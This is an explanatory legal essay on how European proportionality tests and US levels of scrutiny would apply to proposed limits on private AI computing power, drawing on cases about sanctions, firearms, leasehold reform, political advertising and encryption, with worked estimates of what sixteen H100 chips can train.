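# Proportionality tests for restricting private activity to prevent catastrophic risk: computing power, fissile material, chemical precursors and select agents

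## What is a proportionality test, and what limits on computing would face one?

Many courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a restriction on rights goes further than its purpose justifies. The judge asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it, and whether the overall balance is fair. German, Canadian and British courts use versions of the test, as do the European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the European Union. American courts address the same problem through what they call levels of scrutiny.

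Most of the restrictions that reach these courts guard against ordinary harms. A smaller group aims to prevent disasters that are unlikely in any given year but would be very large. It includes company licences for plutonium and enriched uranium, limits on public sales of chemicals that can be used in bombs, and controls on laboratories that keep anthrax and other dangerous germs. In the past few years, researchers and some legislators have proposed adding computing power to the group, because the most capable AI systems depend on very large numbers of specialised chips. Supporters of such limits fear that future systems could cause mass deaths. Opponents regard computers as private property and tools for speech and research, and some American states have written a right to compute into law.

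### One bank and four questions

*Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) illustrates the test well because the UK Supreme Court struck down a government measure even though the danger behind it was extremely grave. On 9 October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the UK financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, one of Iran's large commercial banks, because it believed the bank had links to the country's nuclear programme. It made the order, called a direction, under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008. The Act requires such a direction to be proportionate to the risk to the national interest, and the direction lapses unless Parliament approves it within 28 days. The bank lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal but won in the Supreme Court, by five judges to four on the substance.

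The nine judges agreed on the wording of the test. Lord Reed, who dissented on the result, set it out most fully, and the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) is a plain guide to his account. His first question was whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a protected right. That was not in dispute in Bank Mellat. Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment for the majority, treated preventing nuclear proliferation as a public interest comparable to suppressing terrorism. He ranked the bank's right to the peaceful enjoyment of its possessions, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, well below personal liberty. Most measures to prevent catastrophe would pass this step easily, since hardly anyone objects to that aim.

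The measure must next be connected to its aim, though it need only further that aim as a matter of logic, which is a low standard. A ban on dealing with a bank does make it harder to pay for a weapons programme through that bank, but the direction still failed at this step. On the trial judge's findings, the risk was inherent in banking, and any comparable bank with access to the same markets posed it equally. The Treasury could not explain why it had singled out Bank Mellat, which the majority called arbitrary and irrational. The government's lawyers also weakened its case by defending the direction on grounds that ministers had not given to Parliament, and that partly contradicted what ministers had told it. Lord Sumption relied on the Belmarsh case of 2004, in which the House of Lords had condemned the detention without trial of foreign terrorist suspects while British suspects who posed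 the same threat stayed free.

The third question, the necessity step, is whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim. The qualification matters because, as the American judge Harry Blackmun warned in 1979, any judge with some imagination can think of something a little less drastic in almost any case. Lord Reed repeated the warning and added that this was especially true of a judge "unaware of the relevant practicalities and indifferent to considerations of cost". A court at this step therefore looks for a real alternative that would achieve most of the aim, and it leaves the legislature some freedom over exactly where to draw a line. The majority's two main objections to the direction did not depend on this step.

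Fourth and last, the court weighs the severity of the measure's effects on the people it applies to against the importance of the aim, "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". Because of that qualification, a government can't win on the size of the danger alone, and the court considers how much this particular measure is likely to help. The majority found that singling out one bank, which had already counted against the direction at the second question, was also disproportionate to any contribution it could rationally make to the aim.

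The four dissenters applied the same test to the same facts and would have upheld the direction. They thought the Treasury deserved wide room for judgment in such matters, that it had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone, and that the change in its justification was not decisive. The guide compares proportionality to a "potentially unruly horse laden with value judgments", and Bank Mellat shows that knowing the four questions is not enough to predict how a case will end. Much depends on how strictly judges apply them, which varies with the right and the subject. Lord Sumption wanted an "exacting analysis" of the evidence. Lord Reed noted that in cases about cigarette sales, by contrast, rather unconvincing evidence could be enough to justify a ban on public health grounds.

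The bank also won on procedure, by six to three, because the Treasury had given it no notice and no chance to reply before the direction took effect. Fairness requires the government to give anyone it specifically targets a chance to be heard, unless a statute excludes this duty or consultation would be impractical or defeat the measure's purpose. The duty matters more for an order to cut off a named customer, which closely resembles the order against Bank Mellat, than for a general limit on everyone's chips, which targets nobody specifically.

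### Where the test came from

The test began as a restraint on the police. After its Kreuzberg decision of 1882, which concerned building near a Berlin monument, the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court began to examine whether police measures went beyond what their purpose required. The Prussian code of 1794, which gave the police their powers, did not mention proportionality, so the judges supplied the limit themselves. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later summed it up by saying that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons. After the Second World War, German courts extended the principle to all of public law, and the Federal Constitutional Court came to rely increasingly on the test's last step, the weighing of interests. Critics say this weighing lets judges expand their own power. Petersen (2015), in *Balancing and judicial self-empowerment*, argued from that court's record that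 balancing does not necessarily create judicial power, and that a court must already have some power in order to balance.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg took proportionality from German law and apply it more loosely. The Strasbourg court works in what Lord Reed called a "relatively broad-brush way" and ties the test to the margin of appreciation, the room for judgment it leaves to national authorities. The Luxembourg court's usual formula comes from *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in farming. A ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary, the authorities must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. Britain's four questions come more from Canada, where the Supreme Court set them out in *R v Oakes* (1986). British judges at first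 used only three and later restored the fourth.

### The American levels of scrutiny

In the United States, a court first decides which level of scrutiny applies to a restriction. Under rational basis review, the most lenient level, the court upholds the restriction if a legislature could reasonably have thought it served a legitimate purpose. Under intermediate scrutiny, the restriction must serve an important interest without imposing a substantially greater burden than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means, so the government loses if a less burdensome measure would serve that interest equally well.

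A European judge asks the same four questions about every restriction but varies how strictly to apply them. An American judge first chooses a level of scrutiny, based mainly on what kind of right is at stake. That choice often decides the case, because most laws survive rational basis review and few survive strict scrutiny. Strict scrutiny also has no separate final stage for weighing the benefit of a well-designed measure against the harm it does. In an American challenge to a limit on computing, the parties would therefore argue first about what kind of right the activity involves, and only then about the chips and the risks.

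### What the rules would count

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Legal texts set limits on both the speed of chips, in FLOP per second, and the size of computing jobs, in total FLOP. Chip speeds are usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion (roughly 10^15) operations a second in a common 16-bit number format.

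Training is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does its tasks well. Inference is running the model after training. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. This difference matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a government worried about a dangerous model would find it much easier to prevent its training than to police its use, since no one can be sure of having deleted every copy.

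*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three practical reasons why compute appeals to regulators: large training runs use so much power that they are hard to hide, chips are physical goods that a government can withhold, and operations are easy to count. But compute is only a proxy for danger, even in the strictest proposal. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but chose to count operations because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

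### Four rules, from light to heavy

A court can apply a proportionality test only to rules that legally bind people. Britain has relied largely on its AI Security Institute, which examines new models by agreement with their developers, and this voluntary arrangement restricts no one's rights. Binding rules, enacted or proposed, vary greatly in how much they restrict people, and four of them cover most of the range.

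The lightest limit is a reporting rule that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Several legislatures have passed one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

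The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). None of the three laws makes a developer wait for a permit before training. They also share a weakness in that regulators depend on the developers' own figures. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, the US or the UK. A fixed threshold also becomes lower relative to the industry over time, because the compute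 used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. One group of researchers has recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

A customer-identity rule requires cloud computing providers to identify their large customers and report some of them to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes such a rule, based on the requirement that banks check who their clients are. It would apply above a set amount of computation. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and the government could require providers to refuse service to some customers. Egan and Heim thought the rule would be only slightly intrusive, because providers already count chip-hours for billing. An executive order of October 2023 adopted part of this approach, requiring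 American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and setting a reporting duty for very large clusters. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.

Export control has since revived the idea. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. An operator can hardly tell whether it needs the licence without knowing who its customers are, so the rule encourages identity checks even though it targets hardware. A general customer-identity rule would cover domestic customers too. It would also have to deal with an evasion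 Ansari describes, in which a customer splits a large job among several providers so that none of them sees the whole.

The licensing rule goes further because the private party needs permission first. An owner would need a permit to hold a cluster of AI chips above a set size, or a developer would need one to train a model above a set size. The examples here are proposals. Some researchers have suggested national registers of chips, and others have suggested chips that stop working when a licensed allowance of operations runs out. The most detailed approval procedure is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the institute where Barnett works.

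Under the draft, training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Above that level, the developer would have to hand over all its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total computation. Training could not begin without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse. The draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by the middle of 2025. A national licensing rule could set much higher thresholds and leave out the foreign inspectors.

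The heaviest of the four limits is the possession ban, under which private people may not keep more than a small number of AI chips outside monitored data centres. It also comes from the draft treaty, which sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. A set of chips is over the limit if it exceeds either the combined speed of sixteen H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work jointly on a task. Each government would have 120 days to find every set above the limit and move it to a declared facility open to inspectors. Private owners could keep smaller sets without monitoring, as long as they did not combine them or use them for prohibited training.

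"Ban" is a slightly imprecise word for this, because Scher and colleagues do not ask governments to take ownership of any chips. A large data centre would stay where it is, with inspectors and cameras. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into someone else's building and use it remotely, as cloud customers do now. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues expect few hobbyists to notice the rule. They chose the sixteen-chip threshold partly for enforcement reasons, since they think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, and they accept that it might have to fall to eight.

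The drafters describe their measures as proportionate to the risks and devote a section of their paper to the objection that a less burdensome plan might work, which is effectively the necessity step. They concede that gathering the chips together "might not be strictly necessary" if inspectors could monitor them in another way, such as through tamper-resistant devices on the chips themselves. They expect such devices to take two to five years to develop and hope that fitting them to existing chips would take another one or two. Ansari is less hopeful, citing an estimate of up to four years for development and four more before the devices are widespread. On either view, this less restrictive alternative does not exist yet, so a court's answer at the necessity step could depend on when the case is brought.

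A court would review the domestic laws that implement the treaty, not the treaty in the abstract. Congress passed a statute in 1998 to bind American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a chip agreement would need similar laws, which a private owner could then challenge. The four rules would also come up together in such a case, because a court examining one rule looks for a less intrusive measure, and each lighter rule is an obvious candidate. A government that wanted a possession ban would have to explain why licences would not be enough, and one that wanted licences would have to explain why identity checks would not be enough.

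### What sixteen chips can do

Whether a limit of sixteen chips makes sense depends on what their owner could do with them. Sixteen H100s, at about 10^15 FLOP a second each, have a combined top speed of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second. Chips are often idle until data arrives, so a reasonable assumption is that they average 40% of top speed, or 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, that comes to roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would therefore take the sixteen chips about 50 years, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 500.

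Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format, in which the chip runs twice as fast. The table gives both versions and extends their assumptions to the larger runs.

| Size of training run | 16-bit format, 40% utilisation | 8-bit format, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (draft treaty: approval needed above this) | 18 days | 7 days |
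| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty: prohibited above this) | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act threshold) | 50 years | 20 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 200 years |

On either set of assumptions, a person with sixteen chips could not realistically train a model of the size the EU regulates. The draft's limit has a large margin of safety, and a challenger would point to that margin at the necessity step.

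The drafters have two answers. First, owners can combine their chips. Fifty sets of sixteen chips working together without loss of efficiency could do the 50-year job in one year, so the definition counts linked chips as one cluster. Second, training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years, the requirement would be 81 times smaller, and the 50-year job would take about seven months. Barnett reports estimates of yearly improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold, so the margin could disappear much sooner. The draft treaty would try to preserve the margin by also restricting research into better training methods, which is a second and quite different interference with private activity.

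An owner with sixteen H100s, the most the limit allows, could legally run some of the best open-weight models in the world at home. The chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, and the weights of the top open models take up about 1,000. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider today's models safe enough to use and want to stop the training of more dangerous ones. If a dangerous model became available for download, the sixteen-chip limit would not keep people from running it. Barnett expects that governments would then have to monitor even small clusters, which would affect many more people than the draft rule.

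## How would European courts judge a limit on private computing?

A European who owned more chips than a new law allowed would first challenge the law in the national courts, which apply the European Convention on Human Rights, and could go to the Strasbourg court after losing there. If the limit came from EU legislation, the national judge could ask the Luxembourg court whether it complied with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Neither European court has yet ruled on such a limit, so the best guide is how European judges have decided cases about guns, a yacht, leasehold houses, advertisements and encrypted messages.

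### The rights an owner could invoke

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the Convention entitles everyone to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions, which include chips. It allows a state to take property in the public interest, under conditions set by law, and separately to control how people use their property. A government defending the possession ban would call it a control on use, because owners would still own their chips and would lose only the choice of where to put them and the freedom to run them unmonitored. An owner who could not afford space in a monitored data centre might reply that the ban amounted to a taking. The distinction matters mainly for compensation, which a state must normally pay when it takes property but need not always pay when it regulates use.

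The European Court of Human Rights gives legislatures a wide margin of appreciation on economic and social policy. It accepts their view of the public interest unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". A law must also strike a fair balance between the community's interest and the owner's, and it fails to do so if it leaves someone with "an individual and excessive burden".

Expression gets much stronger protection. Article 10 covers the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, including the form in which people convey them. A state that restricts this freedom must show a "pressing social need", and it has little room to restrict debate on matters of public interest. It is less clear how far Article 10 protects someone who owns processors. An owner could argue that a model is a means of producing and receiving information, and that nobody can make one without chips.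 The argument would be stronger against a rule that stopped researchers from training or publishing models than against a rule about where the hardware is kept.

Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence. It would matter if inspectors could enter a house to count chips, if cloud providers had to hand over customer records, or if a device on a chip reported what the chip's owner was doing. How seriously a court took the intrusion would depend largely on how much the state learned.

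Companies could also rely on Article 16 of the EU Charter, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". That wording subjects the right to regulation, so it protects them only weakly. Under Article 52, a limit on this or any other Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. EU legislators must also consider whether their aims justify even heavy losses for some businesses. But where a measure involves complex political and economic judgments, the Luxembourg court will strike it down only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim.

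### When does a milder alternative matter?

The weight that Strasbourg gives to the necessity step varies greatly, as three of its judgments show.

In *James v United Kingdom* (1986), landlords challenged the Leasehold Reform Act 1967, which let tenants on long leases buy their houses even if the landlord did not want to sell. Under one valuation method, the tenant paid roughly the value of the site and nothing for the building. The landlords argued that tenants already had enough security in their homes, and that expropriation was acceptable only if no less drastic remedy existed. The European Court of Human Rights refused to read "a test of strict necessity" into the property article. It treated alternatives as one factor among several in deciding whether the means were reasonable and the balance fair. It also said that judges should not decide whether Parliament had found the best solution.

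Two other points in James bear on computing. The Act covered only houses below a certain taxable value, and the landlords called this limit arbitrary because a tenant's moral claim did not depend on the price of the house. The Court let Parliament draw the line where it thought the hardship was greatest. A challenger who called a sixteen-chip limit arbitrary would get the same answer. The Court also said that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate, although less than the full market price could be enough. English judges still work from this ruling. Holgate and Foxton (2025), in *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State*, reviewed it and the later Strasbourg cases in a dispute over newer leasehold reforms.

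*Animal Defenders v United Kingdom* (2013) concerned political speech, which has much stronger protection. A campaign group wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates, but British law bans paid political advertising on television and radio all year round, and it counts campaigns of this kind as political. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the margin of appreciation for such speech was in principle narrow, but upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. It treated the ban as a general measure, meaning a rule that applies to situations defined in advance whatever the facts of the individual case. The Court said the central question for such a measure was whether the legislature had stayed within its margin when it chose the rule, not "whether less restrictive rules should have been adopted".

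The Court had several reasons for thinking that it had. An official committee had reviewed the ban in 1998. After Strasbourg found against a similar Swiss ban in 2001, several expert bodies considered whether the British one could survive, and Parliament then re-enacted it without a dissenting vote. Judges in the High Court and the House of Lords also examined it closely. The campaigners proposed letting groups like theirs advertise outside election periods instead. The Court thought it reasonable to fear that wealthy backers would get round any spending cap by setting up many groups that each stayed within it. The ban also left the campaigners free to use newspapers, posters, the internet and broadcast discussion programmes.

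Critics thought the European Court of Human Rights had made the restriction too easy for the government to justify. Ó Fathaigh (2013), in *Animal Defenders v UK*, observed that the Court allowed the government a wider margin of appreciation by calling the ban a "general measure", which it had not done in two earlier rulings on political advertising. Five of the dissenting judges asked in a joint opinion why a restriction on political speech should be easier to justify because it is general. Their question is fair because a general ban silences more people than an individual order does. The majority's best answer was that deciding case by case which groups may advertise would invite delay, litigation and accusations of bias.

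A government defending a limit on chips would stress the point about evasion, because owners could link several permitted sets of chips into one large cluster, just as a rich donor could fund several small campaigns. But the reasoning supports a fixed threshold more than a permit system. Judge Bratza, who voted with the majority, explained that when an official's decision causes the interference, the Court considers whether that decision was necessary in the particular circumstances. An authority that refused one company's training run would therefore have to justify the refusal to that company and could not rely only on the general merits of licensing.

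The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in *Podchasov v Russia* (2024). Russian law required internet communication services to store the contents of all users' messages for six months and records of who communicated with whom for a year. They also had to give the security services whatever was needed to decrypt the messages. For Telegram's end-to-end encrypted "secret chats", complying would have weakened the encryption for every user. The court accepted that criminals use encryption too. But it found the decryption duty disproportionate, because it would affect everyone indiscriminately, including people who posed no threat, and because criminals could exploit any backdoor. It also pointed to calls for other methods of investigation that would leave the protection intact. It held that the law as a whole impaired "the very essence" of the right to private life. Verfassungsblog's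 *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) read the judgment as a message to other European governments considering backdoors.

The kind of right at stake explains much of the leniency in James, but not why Britain won the second case and Russia lost the third, since Strasbourg protects political speech at least as firmly as private messages. The British and Russian laws differed in scope and safeguards. The British ban applied to one type of message on two media and left the speaker free to use others, while the Russian law covered the contents of everyone's communications. British institutions had debated the ban for years, whereas the Russian security services had direct access to stored messages and did not have to show the provider a court order. The Russian measure also made people less secure, which was hard to reconcile with its purpose.

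Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on chips might one day replace their plan to gather the chips in monitored buildings. Such a device would interfere less with property, because owners could keep their hardware at home. But if it reported the content of their work, it would interfere far more with private life and share some of the features that the Strasbourg court condemned in Podchasov. A government choosing between the two would have to decide which right it could more easily justify restricting. A device that only counted operations would be much easier to defend.

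### The ban on semi-automatic weapons

The closest EU precedent on private possession of dangerous objects is *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council*, which the Luxembourg court decided in December 2019. After a series of terrorist attacks, the EU amended its Firearms Directive in 2017 to prohibit civilians, with some exceptions, from acquiring or keeping several kinds of semi-automatic weapon. These included converted automatic weapons, long guns that fold to less than 60 centimetres, and guns fitted with magazines holding more than 20 rounds for a handgun or more than 10 for a long gun. The Czech government asked the court to annul the amendments, and Hungary and Poland supported it.

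The Czech case was strong on the facts. The government said that only one offence in the country over the previous ten years had involved a weapon on the new list, and that the offence was unintentional. The European Commission's own evaluation had found no criminal misuse of semi-automatics converted back to automatic fire. No terrorist in the EU had used a lawfully held weapon of these kinds in the same decade. The Commission had also proposed the law without an impact assessment, so the Czechs argued that legislators could not have known whether it was proportionate. As alternatives, the Czechs suggested pursuing illegal guns and sharing more information between countries, and Poland suggested psychological tests for owners.

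The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected all of this. It said that legislators have broad discretion in such a field, including to some degree over findings of fact, and that it would intervene only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate. Legislators must still show that they actually used that discretion, by setting out the basic facts they relied on. They normally do this with an impact assessment, but they can omit it if a particular situation requires them to and they have enough other information.

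The Commission had used a general study of the old directive, a formal evaluation and nine further studies, and it had consulted national authorities, weapons experts, dealers, collectors and marksmen. Some of the studies found that countries with more handguns had more gun crime, and that stricter rules on access were likely to reduce both gun crime and killings. They also found that nearly all the guns used in European mass shootings had been lawfully held. This evidence was about guns in general and did not refute the Czech figures on the specific models, but the lenient standard of review did not require it to.

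On alternatives, the Court answered that some of the studies did recommend the measures the Czechs and Poles preferred, but as additions to tighter rules on possession, not as equally effective substitutes. A challenger to a chip limit could expect the same answer if experts had recommended reporting rules or identity checks alongside a cap on hardware.

The property argument failed largely because of how the directive treated existing owners. Member states could let people keep weapons acquired and registered before 13 June 2017, so the directive itself did not force anyone to give up a gun. It only prevented new acquisitions, with exceptions for museums, collectors, target shooters and the protection of important sites. *The Court of Justice dismisses the action of the Czech Republic* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019) also describes an exemption for countries where soldiers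 have taken their weapons home for at least 50 years, a condition only Switzerland could meet. The judges accepted the exemption because Switzerland had shown that it could trace the guns and monitor their owners.

The same court upheld the directive again in March 2024, in a Belgian case about weapons converted to fire blanks. Kirst reports in *The Firearms Directive before the Court of Justice (again)* that the court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, had thought parts of the directive infringed the Charter. The judges avoided the conflict by interpreting the directive generously. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of semi-automatic weapons* (2024), states may let existing owners of these converted weapons keep them too.

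Parts of this precedent would transfer easily to computing. Under the directive, someone who holds a permitted semi-automatic and a separate oversized magazine can lose the permit, because otherwise anyone could assemble a prohibited weapon from lawful parts. The draft treaty on superintelligence counts linked chips as one cluster for much the same reason. The Court also thought magazine capacity and barrel-to-stock length were clear enough tests for owners to follow, and a limit stated in chips or memory could be just as clear.

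Other parts of the Czech ruling would not transfer. The draft treaty has no equivalent of the June 2017 date, and its 120-day deadline for moving larger clusters would apply to existing owners, so a court could not say, as in the Czech case, that the law merely prevented future purchases. More importantly, the EU had studies of actual shootings, while a government that wanted to cap private computing would have to rely on forecasts and tests of AI systems. It would need to set out that material before it legislated, because under the Czech ruling a legislature can do without a formal impact assessment only if it has some other factual basis for the law.

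### Judges and national security

British judges have recently given the government even more discretion in cases involving national security. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) decided two test cases on sanctions imposed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Eugene Shvidler is a British citizen and, according to REDRESS's *UK Supreme Court Rules on Sanctions Proportionality* (2025), a long-time associate of the Russian businessman Roman Abramovich. In March 2022 the Foreign Secretary froze his assets worldwide and made it a crime, with a few exceptions, for others to deal with him. That month the Transport Secretary also detained the yacht *Phi* in London. The yacht belongs to Dalston Projects, whose ultimate owner, Mr Naumenko, said he was losing a large charter income. Lord Sales and Lady Rose noted in the lead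 judgment that the government can impose such sanctions on people without alleging that they have done anything wrong.

Both challenges failed, Shvidler's by four judges to one and the yacht company's unanimously. The majority said that a court must assess proportionality for itself, not just check whether the minister reasoned properly. But it gave ministers a wide margin because they know more about foreign policy and security. Solicitors Journal's *Sanctions after Shvidler* points out that this margin applies to all four questions of the test, including the necessity step. This makes the review much less exacting than the analysis Lord Sumption wanted in Bank Mellat.

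The majority's reasoning on the second question, whether the measure serves the aim, is relevant to anyone drafting a limit on computing. Nobody can measure what influences President Putin, and freezing one bank account will not end a war. The judges held that when the public interest is very important, a less direct connection between the measure and its aim may be enough. Ministers only had to show that each sanction plausibly contributed to the combined effect of all of them. Sanctioning Shvidler contributed by signalling to him and to others around the Russian elite that such associations have negative consequences. In weighing the overall balance, the judges accepted that the effect on him was severe and open-ended, but thought that sanctions often have to be both to work. They also relied on a licensing system through which he could get permission to pay for basic needs.

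Lord Leggatt, dissenting in Shvidler's case, agreed that the aim was important enough but found no rational connection between it and freezing Shvidler's assets. He also rejected the idea that ministers are better than judges at deciding whether their own restrictions on a person's liberty are fair, and said that judges who defer on that question abdicate their responsibility. He called it oppressive and unjust that a British citizen could not use his own money anywhere in the world, even to buy food, without the government's permission. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) compares his opinion, in its title, to the lone dissent in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime case on detention without trial that later judges regarded as wrongly decided.

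The ruling gives limited help to a government that can't prove its measure will work. Russia had already invaded Ukraine when ministers acted, and nobody in court doubted how serious that was. The uncertainty was about whether the ministers' response would work. A judge reviewing a limit on computing would also be uncertain about the danger itself, and Shvidler doesn't settle how much deference the government should get in that case. The court's reasoning also depends on ministers' special competence in foreign affairs, so it would fit a rule that carried out a treaty with the United States and China better than one that a domestic regulator had devised for product safety.

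Whether exemptions work in practice would also matter. Solicitors Journal suggests that a sanctioned person can still directly challenge the proportionality of the sanctions by showing that the licensing system failed in their own case. By analogy, a limit on chips would be safer in court if hospitals or universities could obtain exemptions in practice.

### The duty to protect life

A government defending such a limit could also argue that the Convention obliges it to act, since Article 2, on the right to life, requires states to do more than refrain from killing. In 1993 a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in the slum beside it, according to e-lawresources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Grand Chamber held Turkey responsible. It said that a state's primary duty under Article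 2 is to have laws and administrative arrangements that effectively deter threats to life. The duty applies to any activity, public or private, that could put lives at risk, and above all to dangerous industrial activities, according to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

The Court said that rules for dangerous activities must suit the particular activity and its level of risk to life. They must govern its licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must require the people who run it to take practical precautions. If training or running certain AI models counted as a dangerous activity, a state that relied only on developers' goodwill would be in a weak legal position. Xenos makes the general point in *Asserting the Right to Life (Article 2, ECHR)* that industry self-regulation did not prevent human rights violations when states relied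 on it alone.

But the state must have reason to regard the activity as dangerous. In Istanbul an expert report had warned the authorities about the methane two years before the explosion, and the European Court of Human Rights found that they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people nearby. The Court's *Guide on case-law of the Convention* (2025) on the environment discusses the duty under industrial activities and foreseeable natural disasters, which are quite different from private computing. Judges have also disagreed about how readily to apply the duty to dangerous objects. In a case brought by people who had been injured as children, the Court asked the parties about keeping arms and ammunition out of civilian hands but did not decide the point, and some of its judges called the omission puzzling.

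The duty also leaves the choice of rules to the state. The Court said in Öneryıldız that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, who have to set priorities and work within their resources. Licensing the largest data centres might satisfy it without any limit on what people keep at home. A government could cite the case to show that its aim was important and that it had to act. It would still have to explain to an owner with seventeen chips why a permit or a reporting requirement would not have been enough.

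## How would US courts judge a limit on private computing?

An American with seventeen chips would start from a weaker position than a European owner, because US courts normally apply only rational basis review to limits on property. The owner's better argument would be that the limit also restricts speech, which usually brings stricter review, so most of the case would concern the First Amendment.

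### Chips as property

*Williamson v Lee Optical* (1955) shows how easily a law can pass rational basis review. Oklahoma had forbidden opticians to fit or copy lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or an eye doctor, even if they could copy a broken lens by measuring it. The US Supreme Court accepted that the rule might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but upheld it because the legislature might have thought that customers needed prescriptions often enough to justify it, or that it would lead more people to have their eyes examined. The Court supplied these reasons itself and required no proof of them. It also allowed the law to exempt ready-made glasses, because a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time.

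A sixteen-chip limit would easily pass rational basis review. The government could argue that owners might link small clusters into large ones, and the court would not ask how often that happens or whether a hundred-chip limit would be enough. The limit's large margin of safety would hardly matter either, because rational basis review has no equivalent of the necessity step in a proportionality test. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, so an owner who had to move a cluster into someone else's building might seek compensation. A successful claim would make the rule more expensive for the government but would not invalidate it.

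A court would also check that whoever made the rule had the power to make it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts might treat licences for AI models and secrecy rules for AI research. They conclude that no federal agency could impose either measure under existing law, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorise rules of great economic or political importance. Scher is also the first author of the draft treaty on superintelligence, so the two write as supporters of strict controls.

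### When a rule about hardware burdens speech

US law has not fully settled whether the First Amendment covers AI hardware, although Mark and Scher say that it does not. In *Minneapolis Star v Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large papers paid. A company that trains language models could argue that it needs chips as a newspaper needs paper and ink, and that a limit affecting only large developers would single them out in the same way.

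The government would answer with *Arcara v Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The law covered all kinds of buildings, and selling books did not exempt the owner. A limit on AI chips would likewise apply whether their owner used them to train a chatbot or simulate proteins.

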